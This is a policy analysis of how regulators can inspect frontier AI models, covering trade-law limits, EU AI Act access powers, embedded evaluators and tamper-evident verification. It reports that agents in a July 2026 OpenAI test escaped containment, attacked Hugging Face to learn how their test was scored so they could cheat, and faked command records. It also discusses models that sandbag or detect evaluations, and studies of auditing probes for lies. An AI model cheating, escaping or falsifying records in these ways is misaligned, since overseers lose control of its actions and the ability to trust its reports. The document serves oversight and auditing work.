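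The CPTPP allows local storage rules that serve a "legitimate public policy objective", provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism and go no further than the objective requires. The USMCA article has no such exception, so a government would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which cover measures necessary for purposes such as protecting life, or on its national security exception. Under the CPTPP's test or the USMCA's general exceptions, a government would have to explain why a duty to produce records wouldn't be enough, which would be hard to do before a developer had failed to produce them.

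The USMCA's rules on financial services combine the two designs. Article 17.18 forbids local storage requirements for financial companies so long as regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to data held abroad. If access fails, the regulator must, where practicable, give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before requiring local servers. An AI law could copy this sequence, and a developer that delivered its records on time would never need a local server.

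A sealed deposit is easier to defend. Both agreements define computing facilities as equipment for storing or processing information "for commercial use", which arguably leaves out an archive that exists only for regulators. Their digital trade chapters also exclude information held on a government's behalf. That exclusion would probably cover a deposit held for the regulator, but it would not cover a server holding the company's working data.

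Source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write, has separate protection. Article 19.16 of the USMCA bars governments from demanding access to it, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software. But a regulator may require a company to preserve code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against leaks. An inspector could therefore demand the code of a filter that failed, but the article would not clearly allow a rule that every developer deposit its code before launch.

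The CPTPP's ban, in Article 14.17, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, but has no similar exception for regulators. Later agreements vary. The 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan largely follows the USMCA. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, lets regulators examine source code before or after a product goes on sale to check that it complies with the law.

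The source code clauses in the USMCA and the CPTPP don't mention model weights. Programmers don't write weights, so weights don't fit the ordinary meaning of source code, although a developer could argue that they express an algorithm. Test transcripts and change histories are neither source code nor algorithms, so a regulator can demand them without deciding whether the clauses cover weights.

Requiring developers to have a local representative raises a different issue, because Article 10.6 of the CPTPP and Article 12.5 of the US–Korea trade agreement forbid governments to require a foreign service supplier to set up a local office or company. Hiring a law firm as a representative arguably doesn't amount to setting up either, and South Korea's bill would apply only to subsidiaries that already exist. A law that forced every developer to open a subsidiary would be much more open to challenge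 under these agreements.

These limits protect only companies from countries that have signed the agreement. The United States is not in the CPTPP and has no comparable trade agreement with the EU. Its older agreement with Australia restricts local-office requirements but has no clause on data storage. Trade law is therefore less of an obstacle to Australia and the EU in imposing such requirements on the American companies they most want to supervise, though Washington could still retaliate.

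### The risk of extra copies

Duplicate copies of a test file add to the risk of theft. As a rough illustration, suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of theft each year, independently of the others. Over ten years, a single copy has about a 10 per cent chance of theft. With 30 national copies, the chance that thieves get at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and one attack might hit several copies at once, but the total risk rises quickly with the number of copies and depends heavily on the least careful holder.

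Hackers have stolen company files from regulators before. In 2016, they broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and took companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make about $4 million. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had taken documents on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online. Government systems can also be easy to break into, as the Medicare breach showed.

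The danger depends on what the file contains. The weights and the full transcripts of biological tests would be among the worst things to lose, but for most purposes a regulator doesn't need either in its own country. A developer could deposit the rest of the test file described earlier and the history of later changes, after removing working attack code, laboratory methods and personal data from the transcripts. It could keep the complete versions itself.

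Because the developer would make the cuts itself, it might remove whatever was embarrassing. The law could require it to mark every cut with a reason and let officials compare a random sample with the originals on its premises. A regulator would still lose some evidence if the developer stopped cooperating, because officials could no longer make that check.

Redacting a record would often remove little of its value to investigators. In the Medicare case, a transcript with the exploit commands removed could still have helped them decide who was at fault. They could not have used it to rerun the agent, because that would require the model weights on OpenAI's servers.

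## How can a regulator inspect a model that runs in the cloud?

An inspector can test a model whose weights are on another continent by sending it tasks over the internet as customers do, getting deeper remote access to the developer's servers, or travelling to the developer's offices. The developer normally decides which version she gets, how fast it runs and who else can see her questions, but EU law now lets officials set most of those conditions.

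### The EU procedure

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the text as amended to July 2026, gives two grounds. The office can check whether a developer is obeying the act if the documents and answers it has already gathered are not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office doesn't have to try written requests before investigating systemic risks.

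On either ground, the office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the board's approval. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, but it doesn't have to, so a developer can't insist on one to gain time.

If the office asks which tools the model had in the invented network test and gets a vague answer, the Commission can request access to the model. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access.

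The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the rest of the procedure. Article 2 requires the access decision to specify the technical means, tools and components the developer must provide, and the conditions for using them. The decision may also set minimum standards for latency (the delay before a reply) and throughput (the amount of text the system can process in a given time).

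The regulation sets no standard deadline. A developer can ask for an extension before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are adequate and whether a delay would harm the investigation.

### What officials can demand

Article 2 requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Within that limit, it lists several kinds of access the Commission may request. The examples of their use below are illustrative.

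- **The API:** an inspector repeats the break-in test with better tools.
- **Model weights:** she retrains the model slightly to see how easily its safeguards come off.
- **Source code:** she reads how a filter decides which requests to block.
- **Hosting infrastructure:** she checks which filters surround the model and what separates a test from the open internet.
- **System state:** she pauses an agent halfway through a task, changes what it has been told, and sees whether it acts differently.

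An inspector's access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees". A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that something its engineers do every day is too risky or difficult for an inspector. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The regulation allows "access to model weights" but doesn't specify whether the developer must hand over a copy or may keep the weights on its own servers while the inspector works with them. The developer could argue that access through its own servers is enough, and for most tests it would be right, since an inspector can retrain a model remotely. The inspector needs a copy only when the evaluation requires that the developer be unable to watch or interfere.

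### Keeping the test private

The Commission can require a developer to switch off any logging of how officials use the model. Otherwise, the developer could read an inspector's queries and learn which dangers she is looking for. It could then tighten a filter before she finishes, or train its next model on the same tasks. Officials would have to write new tasks, which is slow for a test as elaborate as a simulated company network.

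There is a good argument for keeping the logs on. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails, which record who connected to a server and what they did, to protect against evaluators who steal or leak information. Turning off the logs would remove that protection just when an outsider has the deepest access.

The regulation allows officials to switch off logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. To apply that limit, the developer could sensibly stop recording the content of the queries but keep recording which accounts connected and how much data left its servers. The Commission should also keep its own full log. Otherwise, there might be no transcript of what happened if its test agent broke out onto the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

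### Outside experts

Few regulators employ people who can run a difficult hacking test on a frontier model, so the Commission may appoint outside experts. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel.

The AI Act requires these experts to be independent of every AI developer. To judge this, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

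A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. A shortage of independent experts may be a bigger obstacle, because people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working with the companies that make them. Under the regulation, the Commission must take past contracts into account, which leaves it some room to accept an expert whose connection is minor.

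### The cloud company's part

A developer that rents its servers can't give an inspector full access on its own, because the cloud company controls the buildings, machines and network, and may keep its own traffic records. The access duties in the regulation apply only to the provider of the model. The regulation mentions the "infrastructure used for hosting" the model but does not separately require the cloud company to admit an inspector.

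The developer therefore has to obtain its host's cooperation. A cloud contract that forbids outsiders to examine the machines would be a weak excuse, because the developer must remove "technical or other" constraints, and a contract it signed arguably counts as one. Similarly, the order to switch off logging binds the developer, but the cloud company might keep recording the same traffic unless the developer can instruct it to stop.

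EU financial law handles cloud inspection better. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that uses a cloud service for critical functions must have a contract giving its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. A similar rule for frontier developers would establish an inspector's rights before an inspection began. Until there is one, a cautious developer would add such a clause to its hosting contracts.

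A cloud company that resells a developer's model may add its own filters. An inspector who tests only the developer's API could miss a weaker filter on the cloud company's version, so she may have to test both.

### Four settings for the work

An inspector can examine the model through an API, at the developer's premises or in the regulator's own test environment. A developer may also host embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside the company for long periods.

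| Setting | What the examiner can see | Who controls the conditions | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Replies; with a special interface, also written reasoning, probabilities and internal activity | The developer, unless the law lets officials set them | Computing time; building the special interface |
| Developer's premises | Also complete transcripts, internal documents and staff | The developer controls the building, the data and the timetable | Staff time on both sides; supervising visitors |
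| Regulator's test environment | Everything the model does in the test; its internals if the regulator has the weights | The regulator, though less so if the model stays on the developer's servers | Chips, engineers, and security against theft and escape |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal use and decisions as they happen | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | Permanent staff; keeping them independent |

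Inspecting the model through an API is the cheapest option, and with a special interface the inspector can see much more than a customer does. But she depends on the developer for fast access and the right settings, and without further checks she can't tell whether she is testing the model that the public uses.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much those settings matter. The non-profit METR and its partner Redwood Research used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with this work until the company turned them off. OpenAI also first limited the team to 40 million tokens a minute, then later raised the limit to 400 million. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, reading them all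 once would have taken about two hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the second. The team needed many readings and had only a few days, so the lower limit could have restricted which questions they had time to answer.

At the developer's premises, an inspector can also question staff and learn about records she wouldn't have known to request. But the developer has to screen and escort visitors and assign someone to coordinate the visit, and she may most need to interview its busiest engineers. An EU regulator would also need consent to send her into an American office.

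A regulator that wants more control can build its own secure test environment. The Commission is building one and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about it, according to the German trade publication etailment, citing the technology site Heise. The Commission did not say which models it would test.

Such an environment could work in two ways. The regulator could host the simulated network and the secret tasks while the model answered from the developer's servers. This would be fairly cheap and would leave the weights with the developer, but the developer would still receive every query. The regulator could instead run the model on its own chips, so the developer would see none of the queries. The ten chips needed to hold the two-terabyte model described earlier would cost about $22,000 a month at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. The staff to run them and the security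 to protect the weights would probably cost far more.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even its owner can't read, might eventually let a regulator run secret tasks on a developer's secret weights without either side revealing them to the other. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

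Any regulator that tests hacking agents must be able to contain them. OpenAI has more experience of running such agents than any government, and its agents still escaped containment. If an agent escaped from the Commission's environment and attacked a hospital, the Commission would have caused the kind of incident it was trying to prevent.

### How deep does the access need to be?

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative".

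| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box queries, including to versions without safety training; written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Also log probabilities, filter responses and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Also a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
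| 3 | Also the model's full internal activity and direct access to the filters | Also complete internal test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They suggest the first level for minor updates, the second for models much more capable than their predecessors, and the third for models whose release depends on the result. Practice was well below this when they wrote in January 2026. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with it, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed-weight model.

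These levels are for evaluators whom developers invite. The Commission has the legal power to demand at least the third level of access, as well as access to hosting infrastructure. But because the access has to be appropriate to the purpose, a developer could contest a demand for weights if the officials could answer their question with an ordinary API. The officials would need evidence about when deeper access helps.

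In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues simulated audits while varying the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries, and computing power. The simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to reach a verdict from the information available to it. The lowest level of access provided only the model's final answer. The next level added the scores behind that answer, and higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. The team varied computing power by changing the size of the probe. They ran every combination of the three resources 64 times.

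In one task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. The fairness gap is the difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The team trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data, with gaps of different sizes. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and an auditor needs more outputs to get a better estimate of an average.

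The team also tested whether the probe could catch a dishonest developer. They used 1,500 small models and sometimes answered a query with the model's real response to a different input, chosen to change the prediction without looking odd. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

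With only the final answer, the probe scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries it had. On average, access to the score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Full access therefore gave an average score of only about 0.69. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

The last task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the models classified statements as true or false, and some had instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not those instructions.

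| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 to the probe's score on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral using only the text of the reply, so a rule based on experience with Gemma might give too little access to someone testing Mistral.

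The probe did much worse on kinds of lie it had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For two of the models, it did no better than guessing on lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it would normally give. More training data often made the probe slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, perhaps because it had learned the peculiarities of the original ones. An inspector with access to a model's internals therefore couldn't assume that she would be able to find a new form of deception.

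Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes replace one another, so an auditor who can't get one might ask for more of another. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that some flaws, such as a hidden trigger planted in a model, remain very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. The experiments support both views, depending on the task. Extra queries helped more than access in measuring the fairness gap, but were useless for catching manipulation when the auditor saw only final answers.

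The experiments are too limited to set a legal standard. In the fairness and manipulation tasks, the models had five inputs and three hidden layers, and a frontier model is vastly larger. The lie detection task used real language models but relied on a ready-made set of labelled lies, which no inspector would have for an unfamiliar model. The charts comparing resources show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the auditor's performance. The highest level of access covered only internal activity, not weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues mention separate research in which a team with both discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only an API did not.

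None of the tasks resembles the break-in test, where the inspector mainly needs to know whether the model can get into the network. She can see that from its actions. Better tools, more attempts and a version without safeguards would probably help her more than access to its hidden layers. Access to the internals would be more useful if she suspected the model of failing on purpose.

### What METR could conclude about the Hugging Face breach

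The investigation of the July 2026 breach is the best-documented example of outsiders examining a serious incident inside a frontier developer. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The visit was originally planned for two days, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts.

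The agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and left out similar behaviour in training since May, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

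Within that scope, OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. From these, METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

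The repeat visits made these findings much stronger. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could have left out agents that used the board without attacking anyone. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the board, including some the team already had. The team then took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. They couldn't have made that claim if OpenAI had held them to the original two days.

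The evidence was still imperfect. Most transcripts were missing small parts of an agent's activity, and at least 7 per cent contained places where an agent had faked the record of a command. The fakes the team found were small and obvious, but the team couldn't rule out more convincing ones. The team also had too much text to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it described. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. METR says it had no evidence that Sol lied in its analysis, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

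The larger limitation was that the team could not run the main model. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an "internal-only research model". OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could repeat the test with one condition changed. The team could describe what the agents had done but could not determine whether they would have done something worse in another situation.

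The Decoder reports that METR had already said a thorough investigation would need to include running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. METR got most of the transcripts and some interviews. It could run only the model that accounted for a small share of the agents, and the agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

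OpenAI could redact anything non-public from METR's published report except a broad description of the scope and terms. It allowed METR to quote 30 extracts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report to the company. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted in the report, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, though METR would risk its reputation if it were wrong.

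METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this concern influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its findings. An official with a legal right of access wouldn't have this concern, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

The EU's powers would have removed several of these limits. The Commission could have chosen its own questions, demanded the speed it needed, and asked for access to the training systems. But it might have had trouble getting access to the main model. OpenAI said this model was for research and not for production, so the AI Act's exclusion for research might apply. The Commission would have had a stronger case for access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less important but publicly available. Evidence that the research model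 later helped to train public ones would support an argument that the act applied, but METR did not investigate this.

### Embedded evaluators

A team that arrives after an incident sees only what the company has kept, but embedded evaluators could watch events as they happen. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give similar access.

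Anthropic named its first evaluator six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that staff from the consulting company Accenture, led by its AI business Faculty, will test models and safeguards. They will be able to follow training, observe release decisions, and talk to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. By comparison, METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 of free computing in its six days at OpenAI.

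The pledge is voluntary, and much of it is still vague. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to add other evaluators and that Accenture will work with other developers. Several evaluators could check one another's work, although a firm that works with competing developers has more secrets to protect.

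The main objection is that the evaluator may not be independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that evaluators should not belong to frontier developers, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture's fee may well meet the last condition. But the company makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would have to show that it has no other significant business with the developers it examines.

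METR has been in talks with Anthropic about doing some of the work and funding it itself. It takes no money from AI companies, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR and Accenture would both face similar doubts under the EU's rules for outside experts. Accenture's contract with Anthropic would count against it in any evaluation for the Commission, even of another company's model. The Commission might also ask whether METR's free computing from OpenAI counted as shared resources.

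An embedded evaluator could still be very useful to a regulator. The AI Office has to know enough about a model to justify an evaluation and decide what access to request, and someone inside the company would often learn this first. Anthropic says its evaluators can report incidents, but it doesn't say which ones they must report or to whom. Lawmakers could require evaluators to send certain findings straight to the regulator, and forbid developers from ending an evaluator's contract for doing so.

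## How can an inspector tell that records and models are genuine?

Records may be incomplete or altered. The model an inspector tests may differ from the one customers use, and even the right model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Some of these problems can arise without bad faith, such as when servers lose logs or staff load the wrong version.

Car regulators have already encountered products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists obstacles to auditing AI, including models that deliberately underperform in evaluations.

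### Records that nobody can quietly change

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from a file's contents. One common formula, SHA-256, always gives 32 bytes, whether the file is a single line or a two-terabyte model snapshot. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An official who notes the hash of a transcript in March can recalculate it in December and see whether the file has changed.

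To protect a whole series of records, engineers link the hashes in a chain. Each new hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone edits the transcript of run 12 in the invented network test, the hash of run 12 changes, and so does every later hash up to run 40. An inspector who holds only the last hash can therefore detect the edit. But to check one old entry, the inspector must work through all the later ones. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording AI agents, traces this method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

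A hash tree solves that problem. The developer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one top hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the developer supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. The inspector combines them in order and checks that she arrives at the top hash. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log of a billion entries needs about 30 levels:

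log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30, and 30 × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

Each of the forty transcripts would need a proof of at most six hashes, or 192 bytes. Working systems can need more. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that used 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. The inspector never has to see the other entries, which matters if they are other people's conversations.

The top hash is useful only if someone outside the company holds it, because staff could otherwise change an entry and recalculate the whole tree. The developer should therefore frequently send it to the regulator or publish it. Hourly deposits would total about 280 kilobytes a year. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that this doesn't require a public blockchain, since an organisation can keep a signed internal log and periodically deposit a hash with an outside service.

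Public logs of this kind already protect billions of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Independent parties can check that each new version of the log still contains the old one. Without outside checks, the guarantee is weaker. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes its own software, which has no outside witnesses, as a local evidence mechanism and not a transparency log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's CloudTrail service, which protects cloud logs with hashes but is little help in a dispute with Amazon because it depends on trusting the company.

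Speed is not an obstacle. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports that software designed for networks of small devices processed more than 130,000 log entries a second. At that rate, a billion entries would take about two hours.

Sealing a log also doesn't prevent a developer from deleting private conversations on schedule. The developer can erase the text and keep its hash, so the tree still works and an inspector can see that something was removed. Someone could still guess a very short entry, such as a name, by hashing likely candidates and comparing the results with the kept hash. The developer should therefore add random characters to each entry before hashing it, and erase them along with the text.

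A hash can't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that the log was complete when the developer sealed it. In the Hugging Face breach, some agents had faked the record of a command, and a hash tree would have preserved the fake records unchanged. Similarly, if staff ran the network test sixty times and sealed only fifty transcripts, all fifty would pass the hash check. A law could make omissions harder to hide by requiring software to number each run and deposit the number before the run starts. The developer would then have to explain the ten missing transcripts, although a run outside that software would still go undetected.

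### Comparing the outputs of two models

A snapshot's hash identifies a stored file, but it doesn't show which model the public servers are running. The easiest way to check that is to send the same prompts to the public API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the replies. The replies won't match word for word, so the inspector has to judge whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model.

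*Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed this as a standard statistical problem and applied its test to commercial APIs. The test compares similarity within each set of replies with similarity between the sets:

difference = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

One simple measure of similarity is the number of positions at which two replies have the same character. If one model wrote all the replies, those from different sets are about as similar as those from the same set, so the difference between the two similarities is close to zero.

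Later methods get more information from each reply. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test from that year, which takes one reply per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the trusted copy. The test ranks the API's reply among the copy's replies, using the copy's own probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from low to high. *DiFR*'s own method uses the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. An inspector who knows the seed can rerun a request on the trusted copy and should get almost the same reply, which makes a different model much easier to detect.

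How many prompts she needs depends on how different the models are. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through the three resellers they examined. A common rule of thumb gives the number of questions to put to each service for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm:

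*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two scores and *d* is the gap between them. An inspector would need fewer than twenty questions to expose the resellers, but about 5,600 to tell a model that scores 84 per cent from one that scores 82. A slightly altered version of the same model could easily score that close to the original.

Zhang and colleagues also compared replies with the known response patterns of different models. Of the 24 model services tested, 11 failed this fingerprint check and another 3 deviated substantially. They caution that a match with some other model supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it, and that a pass covers only the period tested. The results also shouldn't count against the leading developers, since individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 resellers the team identified.

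The main weakness of output comparison is that it needs a trusted copy of the model. When a developer withholds its weights, the copy has to come from the developer, so the regulator should check it against a hash deposited on release day. A developer that manipulates its answers is harder to catch. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the simulated auditor did no better than guessing when it saw only final answers. Still, a regulator with a reliable copy could use these tests today.

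### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, can use remote attestation to provide direct evidence of which model is running. When an enclave starts, a security chip hashes the software inside it and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the one she expects.

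Schnabl and colleagues designed an audit that runs in an enclave, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets. The auditor sends the enclave an encrypted test, and the developer sends an encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The statement goes into a public log. A customer who later uses the model in an enclave receives a signed statement with each reply, which lets them check that the audited model produced the reply.

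Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors outside an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost and the lack of a graphics chip multiplied it by about 22, making the audit about 48 times as expensive as ordinary use. It was also about a hundred times slower. The researchers estimate that enclaves with graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times.

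Attestation gives a definite answer about which file the enclave loaded, whereas output comparison gives only a probability. But the inspector has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and in the prototype Amazon was both the manufacturer and the cloud company. Running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also create more places from which the model or the test could leak.

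Physical security matters more to a regulator than to most customers, because a developer that owns its data centre controls the machines. The consultancy noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's declared protection for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. An attestation also has to cover the instructions and filters, not just the weights. Attesting the weights alone would have missed the system prompt change that altered Grok's behaviour in May 2025.

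Companies can already buy hardware attestation. A regulator could reasonably use it for a small model or a secret test set, but the prototype is weak evidence that it would work for a frontier model. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several graphics chips, and the two-terabyte snapshot discussed earlier needs at least ten chips.

### Cryptographic proof of computation

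With a cryptographic proof, the inspector doesn't have to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer can then attach a proof to a reply, showing that the committed model produced that reply from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without the weights.

Checking is cheap because it relies on random questions. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that grid A times grid B equals grid C, and each grid has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about a trillion steps. The inspector can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and check whether

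A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

This takes about 300 million steps. If any number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Current systems use a more elaborate method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds of random challenges (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. The systems below ran on different chips with different settings, so the figures give only a rough idea of progress.

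| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB for 2,048 tokens |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 110 | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |

Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original calculation and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Sable doesn't fully hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

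Anthropic's security researchers built FlashProve with EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and its proofs hide the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof takes about 17 seconds to check, but producing one takes 72 to 94 times as much computing on graphics chips as generating an ordinary reply.

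Proving every reply would take too much computation, but spot checks would be feasible. Suppose a developer used the wrong model for 1 per cent of replies. By the rule of three, a random sample of 300 replies would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these. Proving all 300, at 1,024 tokens each, would take about 47 minutes on one H100 at FlashProve's speed. The developer would have to seal its log of replies before learning which ones the regulator had picked.

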